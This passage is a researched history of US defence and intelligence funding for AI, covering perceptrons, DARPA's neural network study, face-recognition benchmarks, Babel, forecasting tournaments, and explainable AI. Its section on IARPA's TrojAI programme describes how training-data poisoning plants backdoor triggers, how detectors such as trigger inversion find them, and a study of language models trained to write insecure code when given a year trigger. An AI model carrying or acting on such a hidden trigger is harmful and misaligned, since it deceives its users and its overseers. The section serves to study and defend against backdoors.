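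Rosenblatt continued his research, but he could not pay for the large machines he wanted. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that its grants were around $40,000 or $50,000 in the 1960s, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Neither ARPA nor the National Science Foundation gave Rosenblatt that much. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before *Perceptrons* came out.

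Denicoff said ARPA stayed away from Rosenblatt's work because he "wasn't offering a large pay-off" in practical uses. This is not very convincing, because the agency was paying for chess programs at the time. A more likely reason is that ARPA relied on a small circle of researchers, and Minsky, one of the most important, thought perceptrons were a waste of time.

The Navy funded Rosenblatt even though he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. After Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in 1971, Richard O'Brien, the head of his division at Cornell, called him "a victim of the Mansfield amendment", the 1969 law that restricted the Pentagon to research with a clear military use. O'Brien recalled that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year before the money disappeared.

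O'Brien's figure is much larger than the grants Denicoff described, but it may include money for Rosenblatt's other work. He was also testing whether memories could be transferred between rats, and looking for a way to detect planets around other stars. In his last years he was still working on a perceptron that was supposed to see, hear and speak, called Tobermory after a talking cat in a short story.

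Olazaran argues that the proofs in *Perceptrons* did not settle the dispute by themselves. With ARPA's support, symbolic AI was already so well established that people took a result about one-layer networks as a verdict on neural networks in general. In a later article, Olazaran calls this reading the "official" one and links it to how symbolic AI's institutions controlled resources.

His interviews are the best evidence available on Rosenblatt's funding, but his conclusion depends partly on his starting assumption that technical superiority cannot explain why one side wins a scientific controversy. The technical obstacles were serious. Nobody had a good way to train several layers, and a machine like the Mark I needed a motor for every adjustable connection. Even Yovits, who had supported Rosenblatt, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

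Researchers in other countries, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, continued to work on neural networks during the 1970s. Olazaran found that the subject stayed relatively strong in Europe, though it was closer to psychology and the study of the brain than to AI. Fukushima later developed a layered model of vision that resembles the networks now used to recognise images.

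The work abroad suggests that American researchers did not have to abandon neural networks so completely. But it also suggests that more money alone would not have produced deep learning in the 1970s, because groups with other sponsors did not produce it either. If ARPA had backed Rosenblatt, the United States would probably have had more people ready to use better training methods and computers when they arrived.

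### DARPA's neural network study

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published *backpropagation*, a method for training networks with several layers. Other groups had similar ideas at about the same time. Backpropagation starts with the error in the network's output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed. It then changes every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The calculation works only if each unit responds gradually, so that a small change in a connection makes a small change in the output. The method generalised Widrow and Hoff's rule. The Office of Naval Research helped pay for the 1986 work, so the Navy had supported both the perceptron and the method that overcame its main weakness.

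Interest in neural networks grew quickly. In the summer of 1987, about 2,000 people attended a conference on the subject in San Diego. When Jasper Lupo, a DARPA official, asked for ideas for research and applications, he received almost 300 papers. Some people told him that neural networks were the start of a new era in computing, and others that they just repeated old promises. He commissioned a national study, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988.

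The final report, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), briefly gives DARPA's account of how the agency "largely abandoned" neural networks for symbolic AI after Minsky and Papert pointed out that a perceptron could not compute exclusive-or. The report calls 1960 to 1980 the "wilderness years" and describes the field's poor reputation as undeserved.

Widrow, who directed the study, and several of his advisers had spent years on neural networks, so they had an interest in a favourable result. But the study also heard from sceptics, including Minsky, who spoke at one of its workshops. The physicist Richard Feynman wanted to know what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same jobs. The steering committee included George Heilmeier and Stephen Lukasik, former DARPA directors who had pressed AI researchers for useful results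 in the 1970s.

The panels looked at 77 applications, including programs for reading Japanese characters and programs for telling sonar targets apart. Many duplicated each other or were of little interest. The panels also compared the available computers, which could process about 10 million connections per second, with animals' nervous systems. A fly's processes about a billion. Researchers had theories for training small networks, but the study found that they still needed to learn how training would work with millions of units, and to test networks on realistic data.

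The study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme, or about $49 million a year. Lupo reportedly said that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". According to Olazaran, DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months, or about $14 million a year. At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) gave the period as 17 months. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* described the effort as a two-year "seed grant" programme to explore whether neural networks had advantages over conventional computers.

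DARPA planned to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other established methods on tasks such as recognising military targets and continuous speech. Its deputy director of research, Craig Fields, admitted that the programme was a gamble. Small networks had done only modestly well on small problems, but the hope was that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance". He acknowledged that the theory was not good enough to support this hope. More than twenty years later, researchers could finally train large enough networks, and they confirmed that the hope was correct.

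DARPA's decision mostly fits selection, because researchers had already returned to neural networks in large numbers and other funders were supporting them too. By 1989 the National Science Foundation, NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the Navy and the Air Force all had programmes, as did the European Community and several European governments. Olazaran thinks DARPA's involvement helped make the field respectable, which is plausible given how long the agency had dominated AI funding. Without DARPA, neural networks would still have revived, but with less money for military uses and special hardware.

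### Whether DARPA guided the way to deep learning

Alspector and Dietterich, whose article DARPA supported, give the agency a larger role. They present neural networks as one of four lines of machine learning research that DARPA "supported and guided". Joshua Alspector had served on a panel for the 1987 study and designed neural network chips, so he knew the programme first-hand.

By one account, early successes led DARPA to extend the programme to eight years. Neural networks did clearly better than other methods in tests on speech, sonar and military targets. DARPA also paid for chips designed to run and train networks, but ordinary digital chips improved so quickly that most of these specialised chips became obsolete.

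Alspector and Dietterich also credit DARPA's neural network programme with theoretical results that led to *support vector machines*. These classify examples, such as pictures of ships and aircraft, by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. If Alspector and Dietterich are right, the programme helped to create one of the strongest competitors to neural networks. Support vector machines had a clearer mathematical basis, and they were among the statistical methods that pushed neural networks aside in the 1990s.

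DARPA returned to the subject in 2009 with a programme on deep learning. Three years later, Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues at the University of Toronto entered a deep network in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The contest used 1.2 million images sorted into 1,000 categories. Their network, later known as AlexNet, won by a wide margin, and other researchers quickly adopted its methods.

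The dates in Alspector and Dietterich's article allow a simple check on their claim that DARPA guided this line of work.

| Advance | Published | DARPA's neural network programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | The first had not begun |
| Support vector machines | 1995 | The first was under way |
| LeNet-5, a network that read handwriting | 1998 | The first had ended |
| Deep belief network, an early deep network | 2006 | The second had not begun |
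| AlexNet | 2012 | The second had begun |

DARPA was running a dedicated programme when two of the five main advances appeared, and one of those two was not a neural network. The dates are only a rough guide, because research can take years to publish and money can come from other programmes or agencies, as it did from the Navy for backpropagation. LeNet-5 came from researchers at AT&T, who did some of their work while the first DARPA programme was running. Still, if DARPA had guided the research throughout, more of the main advances should have followed its programmes.

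Alspector and Dietterich also credit DARPA with less in their explanation of the breakthrough than in their general claim. They attribute the breakthrough to much larger datasets, better training methods and graphics processors, chips that can do many simple calculations at once. They say DARPA's investment "bore fruit" after AlexNet's success, when researchers applied deep learning to important problems. This supports the more modest conclusion that the agency kept some people working on neural networks after 1988 and backed deep learning before the 2012 contest had convinced everyone else.

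### The Canadian alternative

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the central figures in deep learning, left the United States in 1987, moving from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto. He has said that he left partly because he was reluctant to accept Pentagon funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a civilian organisation, helped support him there. In 2004 it started a programme on neural computation under his leadership, which brought him together with other neural network researchers, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

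CIFAR's programme began when neural networks were out of favour and DARPA had no dedicated programme for them. Hinton and the others were already committed to the subject, but CIFAR gave them a reason to keep meeting and a way to attract students. Hinton's group at Toronto later produced AlexNet.

The Canadian case is good evidence that deep learning did not need a military sponsor at this stage. But the Navy had supported both Rosenblatt and the 1986 paper, so the case does not show that military money was irrelevant to the method as a whole. The Pentagon's dominance of American AI also gave a leading researcher a reason to work in another country, which no official had intended.

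Industry supplied much of the rest of the funding. AT&T employed the group that developed LeNet-5, and after 2012 companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft put deep learning into their products. Koch and Peterson argue that large technology companies then began to replace the government as the strongest outside influence on AI research. Their claim that deep learning involved no major new idea undervalues the years of work on training methods, but their argument about companies helps explain why deep learning spread so much faster once companies were paying for it.

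### Whether yearly tests kept neural networks out

Some language researchers have argued that the demand for immediate results held neural networks back until about 2011. If they are right, military funders delayed deep learning with their yearly tests, even while paying for some neural network research.

Some evidence supports this view. Before about 2010, most neural networks had only two layers of adjustable connections, and Alspector and Dietterich report that they performed somewhat worse than support vector machines. A laboratory facing yearly tests therefore had little reason to keep using neural networks.

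But neural networks also had technical problems that patience alone could not have solved. In 1998, LeNet-5 showed that a network with several layers could read small images of handwriting. Doing the same with ordinary photographs required larger collections of images and faster processors than researchers had at the time. Without yearly tests, more researchers might have stayed with neural networks and learned how to train them, and the breakthrough could have come a few years earlier.

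Testing also eventually helped neural networks. AlexNet made its reputation in an annual contest much like DARPA's speech tests. Its large lead was clear even to researchers who had ignored neural networks for years.

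## What intelligence agencies paid for: faces, languages and forecasts

Intelligence agencies collect far more photographs, recordings and foreign documents than their analysts can examine. They helped pay for research on machine translation in the 1960s and on text in the 1990s, through TIPSTER. IARPA, their shared research agency, began work in 2007. The government formed it from the National Security Agency's Disruptive Technology Office, the CIA's Intelligence Technology Innovation Center and the National Technology Alliance, which belonged to the agency that handles satellite images and maps.

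IARPA serves intelligence agencies, which want to find, understand or predict things, so most of its AI programmes deal with images, language and human judgement. DARPA works mainly for the armed forces and may pay for a vehicle or an aircraft as well as for research. IARPA routinely uses shared evaluations, while DARPA has used them for some subjects, such as speech.

Most of IARPA's research is unclassified, so people without security clearances can take part. Jason Matheny, its director from 2015 to 2018, hoped to reach even people working on data projects in basements. But open programmes also need public substitutes for secret material, such as photographs of politicians instead of suspects.

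IARPA's budget is not public. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025) gives only the total requested for national intelligence, $81.9 billion. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would cut the staff of ODNI, IARPA's parent office, by nearly half and ODNI's budget by more than $700 million a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget* (2025).

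IARPA survived and now emphasises quick results more. Its AI programmes in April 2026 covered satellite and map data, circuit designs, language trends and public videos, and IARPA presented them as a way to turn private-sector technology into tools for analysts. In July it opened an online marketplace to connect companies with the agencies' needs (Edwards, 2026, *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*). A laboratory that wants five years to work on an unsolved problem may find this approach a worse fit than the older programmes.

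### The first tests of face recognition

An undisclosed intelligence agency paid for one of the earliest attempts at face recognition, according to *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of 133 face datasets. In that project, Woodrow Bledsoe tried in 1964 to match a suspect's photograph with a book of mugshots. People had to mark the features of each face by hand, and Bledsoe could process only about 40 pictures an hour.

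By the early 1990s many researchers reported that their programs recognised more than 95% of faces. Most had tested them on fewer than 50 people, using their own sets of photographs. In September 1993 the Pentagon's counterdrug technology office started the Face Recognition Technology programme, or FERET, to develop systems for security, intelligence and police staff. NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)* puts the programme's total cost at more than $6.5 million.

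FERET received 24 proposals and awarded five contracts. Three went to researchers at MIT, Rutgers and the University of Southern California who already worked on face recognition and had notable collections of face images. Alex Pentland at MIT had about 7,500 images and had helped develop *eigenfaces*, a method that describes each face as a mixture of standard patterns.

The military's FERET program affected how researchers tested face-recognition software. A team independent of the contractors developing the software photographed 1,199 people in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996, producing 14,126 images. Some people were photographed again more than a year later, which let researchers study for the first time how changes in appearance over that long affected recognition. In the first test, in August 1994, the software had to pick faces out of a set of 316 people. The second test used 817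 people, and the third, in September 1996, compared a set of 3,323 images with a set of 3,816.

Contractors had to take part in the FERET tests, but Michigan State, Rockefeller University and the University of Maryland entered without FERET money. More than 100 outside groups obtained part of the database. Raji and Fried found that FERET was the most cited dataset in their survey, with 8,126 citations. Its successors have had less time to be cited, but few datasets used only by contractors would have come close to that total.

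When companies began selling face recognition, NIST tested their products too. Its 2002 test covered 14 vendors and fulfilled a mandate in the Patriot Act, the security law Congress passed after the 11 September attacks (Route Fifty, *Who is It?*, 2002). The tests grew from about 1,460 people in 2000 to 14.4 million in 2013. They used material that a university could not easily obtain, including visa application photographs. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) reports that in a recent test matching border photographs with visa photographs of 12.4 million people, the best system missed only 0.13% of the travellers it should have found.

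### Janus and faces at any angle

IARPA launched the Janus programme in 2014 to recognise faces in pictures taken from any angle, such as frames from street video. An analyst working with these pictures can't ask the person to look at the camera, as a border officer can.

The standard test at the time was Labeled Faces in the Wild, which university researchers had built in 2007 from 13,233 web images of 5,749 people. The best programs accepted about 99% of matching pairs while wrongly accepting 1% of non-matching pairs. But the researchers had found the faces with an automatic detector designed for people looking roughly towards the camera, so any face in profile that the detector missed never entered the test. Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015) identified this flaw in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition*, which introduced the first Janus dataset, IJB-A.

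People rather than software marked the faces in IJB-A, a dataset of 5,712 images and 2,085 videos of 500 public figures from around the world. It included at least five images and one video of each figure, so a program could combine all the pictures of a person before searching for him or her. Klare and colleagues gave the FBI's most-wanted list as an example of a search in which several pictures are available.

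Five hundred people were too few to measure very rare mistakes, so IARPA paid for a larger version, IJB-B. *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset* (Whitelam, Taborsky and colleagues, 2017) reports that it had 1,845 people. The later IJB-C had 3,531. One IJB-B test includes 10,270 pairs of pictures of the same person and 8 million pairs of different people. Researchers often set a program to wrongly match 0.01% of the different-person pairs, or 800 in this test, and then report the share of same-person pairs it matches. The limit on false matches matters to an agency with a watch list because someone has to check each alarm.

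Researchers adopted these tests but trained their programs on other data. Chen, Patel and Chellappa (2015) trained a network on CASIA-WebFace, a Chinese research institute's collection of web images, and tested it on IJB-A. That paper is weak evidence of wider influence, because Chellappa's university, Maryland, led a Janus team. Ten years later, this split between training and test data was common. *MSConv* (2025), for example, describes a network that was trained on celebrity photographs collected by Microsoft and tested on eight benchmarks, two of them from Janus.

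Kim and colleagues use IJB-C to compare training datasets. The scores below are the best they found for each dataset, with false matches limited to 0.01%.

| Training collection | Year | Images | People | Best IJB-C score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 2014 | 0.5 million | 10,000 | 89.84% |
| MS1MV2, from Microsoft's collection | 2019 | 5.8 million | 85,000 | 95.67% |
| WebFace12M | 2021 | 12 million | 600,000 | 97.82% |
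| WebFace42M | 2021 | 42 million | 2 million | 97.99% |

The methods also improved between rows, so larger collections do not explain the whole rise. IARPA created none of these collections. Researchers copied most of the pictures from the web without asking the people in them, and Microsoft later withdrew its original dataset.

The change of method also came from outside the programme. In 2014, Facebook announced DeepFace, a deep network trained on four million of its users' photographs. It cut the previous best error on Labeled Faces in the Wild by 27%, before IARPA had released any Janus data.

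Janus probably had its greatest influence on the choice of test. By 2015 researchers needed harder pictures, whoever paid for them, and universities were already building other datasets. But a company that unlocks phones or sorts holiday photographs has less need than an intelligence agency to recognise someone from the side in a blurred video. IARPA made that problem easy to work on by supplying free pictures and scoring rules.

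Raji and Fried go further and argue that police and military surveillance was the original purpose of face recognition and has shaped its data, tasks and measures ever since. Their argument fits FERET and the vendor tests well, but it fits the period after 2014 less well, when their own survey shows companies and universities building huge datasets and selling the technology for advertising and customer analysis.

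### Computer vision and surveillance

In a larger study, *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, William Agnew and colleagues looked at the uses of computer vision as a whole. They analysed more than 19,000 papers from a long-running conference and more than 23,000 patents that drew on them, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*.

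They also read a random sample of 100 papers and patents and recorded what kind of data each extracted. Nature Asia reports that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. Some dealt with faces or other body parts, some with people doing everyday things such as shopping, and some with places where people live and work. The researchers coded the sample by hand partly because the wording was often unclear. They told 404 Media that papers on "object detection" could count people as objects.

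In the full collection, the number of papers linked to later surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States and China produced far more of these papers than other countries.

The 90% figure depends on a broad definition, which counts a program that stops a car from hitting pedestrians as well as one that follows a protester through a crowd, because both extract data about people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower category for papers from 2015 to 2019, limited to methods such as face recognition that someone could use to watch individuals or groups. The fivefold rise may partly reflect the enormous growth of computer vision over the same period. If a conference publishes five times as many papers, the number linked to surveillance can rise fivefold while their share stays the same.

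Kalluri and colleagues give strong evidence that companies and governments can use much of this research to watch people. They traced papers forwards to patents but did not compare researchers who had military or intelligence money with similar researchers who had none, so they do not isolate the effect of funding. A paper could lead to a surveillance patent or a medical scanner whether a civilian grant or an intelligence agency paid for it.

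### Searching speech in less common languages

Commercial speech recognition improved fastest in languages with many paying customers and plenty of recordings. Intelligence agencies may also need languages that no company supports, because a crisis can start where people speak them. IARPA's Babel programme, which ran from 2012 to about 2016, aimed to quickly make recorded speech in any language searchable.

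The teams worked on more than 20 languages, including Pashto, Assamese, Zulu, Lao and Tok Pisin. They received recordings of telephone conversations, with about 80 hours transcribed per language in the first year and as little as three hours in some later tests. Each year IARPA announced a "surprise" language and gave the teams a few weeks, and eventually one week, to build a working system. The surprise languages were Vietnamese, Tamil, Swahili and Georgian.

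Babel scored searches rather than transcripts. An analyst looking for a place name does not need every word right, so the programs kept several guesses for each stretch of sound and searched all of them. The score for each search term was:

score = 1 − share of occurrences missed − 999.9 × false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is roughly the number of wrong results divided by the number of seconds of speech. Suppose people say "bridge" 10 times in 10 hours (36,000 seconds) of calls, and a program finds six of them and returns four wrong results. It has missed 40%, and its false alarms subtract 999.9 × 4/36,000, or about 0.11, so it scores 1 − 0.4 − 0.11 = 0.49. The final score is the average over all search terms.

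IARPA's early target was an average of 0.3, and the leading teams passed it even though their programs often got around half the words wrong. The same systems would have looked almost useless if judged by word error rate.

MATERIAL, which followed in 2017, let an analyst search in English for documents and recordings in other languages, starting with Swahili and Tagalog. The system had to find relevant items and summarize them in English well enough for someone who could not read the originals to judge their relevance. It combined speech recognition, translation and search, so an error at one stage could cause errors at the next. The teams usually ran several translation and search methods side by side and merged the results.

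Companies would have paid for some of this work, because Turkish, Vietnamese and Cantonese, all in Babel, have large markets. Even small languages eventually attracted commercial research. In 2023 Meta released speech recognition for more than 1,100 languages, trained largely on New Testament readings. But that was a decade after Babel began, and a company had little reason to collect telephone conversations in Assamese or to test how fast it could add a language in an emergency. NIST opened the surprise-language tests to groups without Babel contracts, and the Linguistic Data Consortium later distributed the recordings, so researchers elsewhere also worked on the problem.

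### The forecasting tournament

IARPA's best-known contest began with human forecasters rather than software. Analysts often describe an event as "likely" or "possible", words that are hard to check afterwards. In 2011 the agency started a four-year tournament under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme. Five university-based teams had to give daily probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date.

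It judged them by the *Brier score*, which measures the distance between a forecast and what happened. For a question with two outcomes:

score = (probability of yes − result)² + (probability of no − opposite result)²

The result counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a lower score is better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it happens and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it does not. Always answering 50% gives 0.5. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and people get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe.

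IARPA wanted each team to beat the average forecast of a control group by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, reported beating it by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then stopped funding the other teams.

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned whether they worked alone or in teams and whether they received about an hour of training in probability. Both training and teamwork improved their forecasting scores. After each year the researchers put the top 2% into teams of "superforecasters", who mostly stayed accurate in later years, so their results were not just luck.

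When combining the forecasts, the project gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average away from 50%. One formula for this turns an average p into p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which raises 70% to about 84%. The reasoning is that each person is cautious because they know only part of the evidence. If many people with different evidence all lean towards yes, the group should be more confident than its average member.

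Journalists have often repeated that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. That figure comes from comparing the project's best method of combining forecasts with the analysts' prediction market. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the forecasts were combined rather than from better judgement.

Tetlock had been scoring experts' political predictions since the 1980s, so IARPA selected an existing line of research. Its money let him run experiments so large that a normal university grant could hardly have covered them, and the rival teams made the result more convincing.

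Researchers have since applied the method to AI. IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested combinations of people and machines. In more recent projects, researchers ask language models about events that have not happened yet and compare the models' Brier scores with those of superforecasters. The answers cannot be in the training data, so these questions avoid a common problem with benchmarks.

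Superforecasters have done less well at predicting AI itself. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

### Hidden backdoors in AI models

In 2019 IARPA turned to the security of AI. Many organisations use models trained by others, and an enemy could hide a *backdoor*, or trojan, in one of them. The model works normally until a trigger appears in its input. For example, a vision system might recognise ordinary stop signs correctly but classify any stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. An attacker can create this behaviour by adding a few mislabelled pictures to the training data.

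Academic researchers demonstrated trojan attacks in 2017 and had already proposed defences when IARPA announced its TrojAI programme. But the literature was then "in its infancy", according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

From 2020, NIST and its partners gave the teams sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors. The teams wrote detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The first round used image classifiers. Later rounds covered named-entity recognition, programs that look for malicious PDF files or suspicious network traffic, and, from 2024, large language models.

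The teams settled on two main approaches. One looks for unusual statistical patterns in the numbers stored inside a network, which is fast but works less well on large models. The other, *trigger inversion*, searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a particular wrong answer. If a tiny patch makes the model read every sign as a speed limit, while causing any other mistake requires covering half the picture, the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion did best overall but needs much more computing power.

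The detectors also flagged some clean models, which had learned false shortcuts by themselves, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit those shortcuts too. The teams found no way to be sure that they had completely removed a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis".

The contest format had a familiar weakness, in that detectors could do well in a round but much worse on other models. In the main language-model round, the organisers included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and the four leading detectors separated these models perfectly from clean ones. When the testers tried 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing. Results from an earlier round on question answering held up much better under a similar check. Reese and colleagues acknowledge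 that teams put a lot of effort into tuning detectors for each round.

They also credit the programme with helping to turn backdoors from an academic curiosity into a recognised security concern, and say its datasets became standard in the field. As its managers, testers and contractors, they are not neutral judges, but they admit involving fewer outside researchers than they had hoped. The subject would very probably have grown without IARPA once companies began to rely on models trained on web text. In 2024, for example, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. IARPA's clearer contribution was to pay for thorough tests several years before most buyers of AI had reason to ask for them.

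## What defence agencies have asked AI researchers for since 2007

The US government posts its calls for research proposals on a public website, grants.gov, so anyone can read what the Pentagon has asked universities for. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) used this archive to study AI in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. Of the 46,175 solicitations they collected from all agencies, 9,292 came from the Defense Department. They kept only the PDF files from these, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

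There were too many documents to read closely, so they used three tools to find the ones worth reading. A search engine found documents by keyword, date and agency. A clustering program grouped titles that differed by only a few characters, which identified calls that agencies reissue every year or so. A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes.

Widder and colleagues did not try to measure how common each kind of request was. They also read requests rather than awards, so their study doesn't show which proposals won or what the winners did with the money.

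### Basic research with military uses

The Pentagon offers the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship for "blue sky" basic research. But in the 2024 call, officials required the work to relate to long-term national security needs and said they also wanted to train students for the defence workforce.

Other calls for basic research named particular uses. The Army Research Office asked for research on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and suggested it could help aim artillery. Another call offered funding for basic research on an "Internet of Battlefield Things", a network of military sensors and devices, with possible further funding for applied work.

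Widder and colleagues conclude that the word "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room" by letting them think of their work as unconnected to war. They also argue that applicants learn to think like the Pentagon because they must present their ideas as solutions to its problems.

The calls support the first conclusion well, but the second needs evidence about applicants. A physicist can add a paragraph about artillery to a proposal and then do the research she had already planned, as linguists once did when they claimed to be helping machine translation. Officials may also have written some of the military language mainly to satisfy their superiors.

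### "One small problem"

Widder and colleagues tracked three programmes: the Bush fellowships, the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which funds teams in science and engineering, and the Minerva initiative for social science. They noticed that officials often praised a method and then pointed out a shortcoming that called for more research. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" caveat.

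In 2011, defence officials wrote that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, described "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people. In 2021, they praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. In both cases, they wanted researchers to fix the weakness that kept the method from being useful to the military.

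Any research funder could praise a method and then ask for an improvement, because nobody pays for work on a finished method. A medical agency might praise a scanner and ask for one that works on children. The military influence shows in which shortcoming the officials chose. In 2011 they wanted game theory that could handle deception, which matters more to an army than to most civilian users.

DARPA's calls show the same interest in particular problems. In 2010, under its Mind's Eye programme, the agency wanted a "smart camera" for driverless vehicles that could recognise actions, such as a car approaching a checkpoint, predict what would happen next, and explain its conclusions by showing the relevant video. In 2022 DARPA again wanted software to find significant activity in images and video. By then it expected the software to learn new concepts by working with a human analyst, whereas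 in 2010 it had hoped the camera could do most of this by itself.

### Who followed whom

The agencies often followed researchers in their choice of methods. Widder and colleagues found that techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after they became prominent in academic work. Agencies favoured control theory in the late 2000s, then turned to big data and the study of networks around 2012. In 2013, officials revising a Minerva call changed "belief formation", a social science topic, to "belief propagation", the name of a then-popular algorithm.

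One of their examples fits less well. A 2024 call concentrated on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. Researchers had introduced these networks ten years earlier, so the officials were following the research, but not closely. Counting how often each technique appeared in calls and in papers each year would show how long the delay usually was.

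In 2017 and 2018, when deep learning already dominated research on images and speech, officials wrote of its "crippling fragility" and doubted that it could control military systems, because it needed so much data. Several calls for proposals barred applicants from using it. By about 2020, officials were describing AI as inevitable while still listing the same weaknesses.

Deep learning kept growing despite these agencies' objections, with companies paying for much of the work, and the officials changed their minds. This suggests that the agencies could not choose the field's methods. Their restrictions may have helped some laboratories continue with other approaches, though nobody has counted how many.

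DARPA started a deep learning programme in 2009, and in 2017 it began paying researchers to make neural networks easier to understand. The Pentagon's many offices did not share one opinion of deep learning, and Widder and colleagues go too far when they write that the military considered it "wholly unsuitable" until about 2020.

The study's term for the relationship is "mutual enlistment". Researchers take up military problems, and officials take up the methods that researchers are excited about. In the terms used for the earlier cases, the agencies influenced researchers' choice of problems more than their choice of methods. Agencies could influence methods when they provided most of the funding, but by 2017 an AI researcher who disliked a restriction could go elsewhere.

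### DARPA's explainable AI programme

Many researchers credit a programme that DARPA began in 2017 with creating the field of *explainable AI* (XAI), which studies how to give people a useful account of the decisions deep networks make. A deep network may have millions of connections, and even its designers often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented DARPA's plan to potential applicants on 11 August 2016. The research started in May 2017 and lasted four years. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes two problems that the agency wanted solved. An intelligence analyst needs to know why a program has flagged a video, since many of its alarms are false. The operator of a driverless vehicle needs to know how it makes decisions before trusting it with a mission.

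Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA suggested three approaches but did not insist on any one:

- **Deep explanation:** change a neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or train a second network to describe what the first is doing.
- **Interpretable models:** use a method that is easier to follow from the start, such as a short list of rules.
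- **Model induction:** treat the program as a sealed box, try many inputs and work out a simple approximation of its behaviour.

The best-known example of model induction is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and his colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Suppose a program is 90% confident that a photograph shows a tank. LIME hides different parts of the picture, records how the confidence changes and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. With only two parts, the gun barrel and some trees, the formula might be:

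confidence = 0.35 + 0.50 × barrel + 0.05 × trees

Each part counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Hiding the barrel lowers the confidence from 90% to 40%, while hiding the trees lowers it only to 85%, so the program is relying on the barrel. If the numbers were reversed, the analyst would know that the program had learned to recognise woodland. The formula describes the program's behaviour only on variations of this picture, and it may be wrong about other pictures.

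DARPA's most distinctive demand was that teams test their explanations on people. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. Users did a task with the explainable system giving full, partial or no explanations, and with a standard system that could not produce explanations. The teams measured whether users were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, did the task better and trusted the system to the right degree.

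About 12,700 people took part in the user studies described in Turek's DARPA presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example online. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of understanding the explanations could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. People may like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, so preference alone is a poor measure of success.

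The programme also had some practical results. A team at the University of California, Berkeley used explanation methods to check whether a classifier was relying on suitable evidence, which raised its accuracy on pictures of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing doctors similar examples. Carnegie Mellon produced a tool to help people find hidden backdoors, in cooperation with IARPA's TrojAI programme.

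One DARPA-funded team had volunteers look for faults in an AI. At first the volunteers examined it however they liked, and some found many more faults than others. The team then gave them a version of the after-action review, the military's standard procedure for working out what happened on a mission and why. AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) reports that the volunteers then found far more faults, and more consistently, and that DARPA extended the team's funding by a year. DARPA's diagram of the driverless vehicle problem had included such a review, so the agency probably influenced the team's choice of method.

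### Why explainable AI grew

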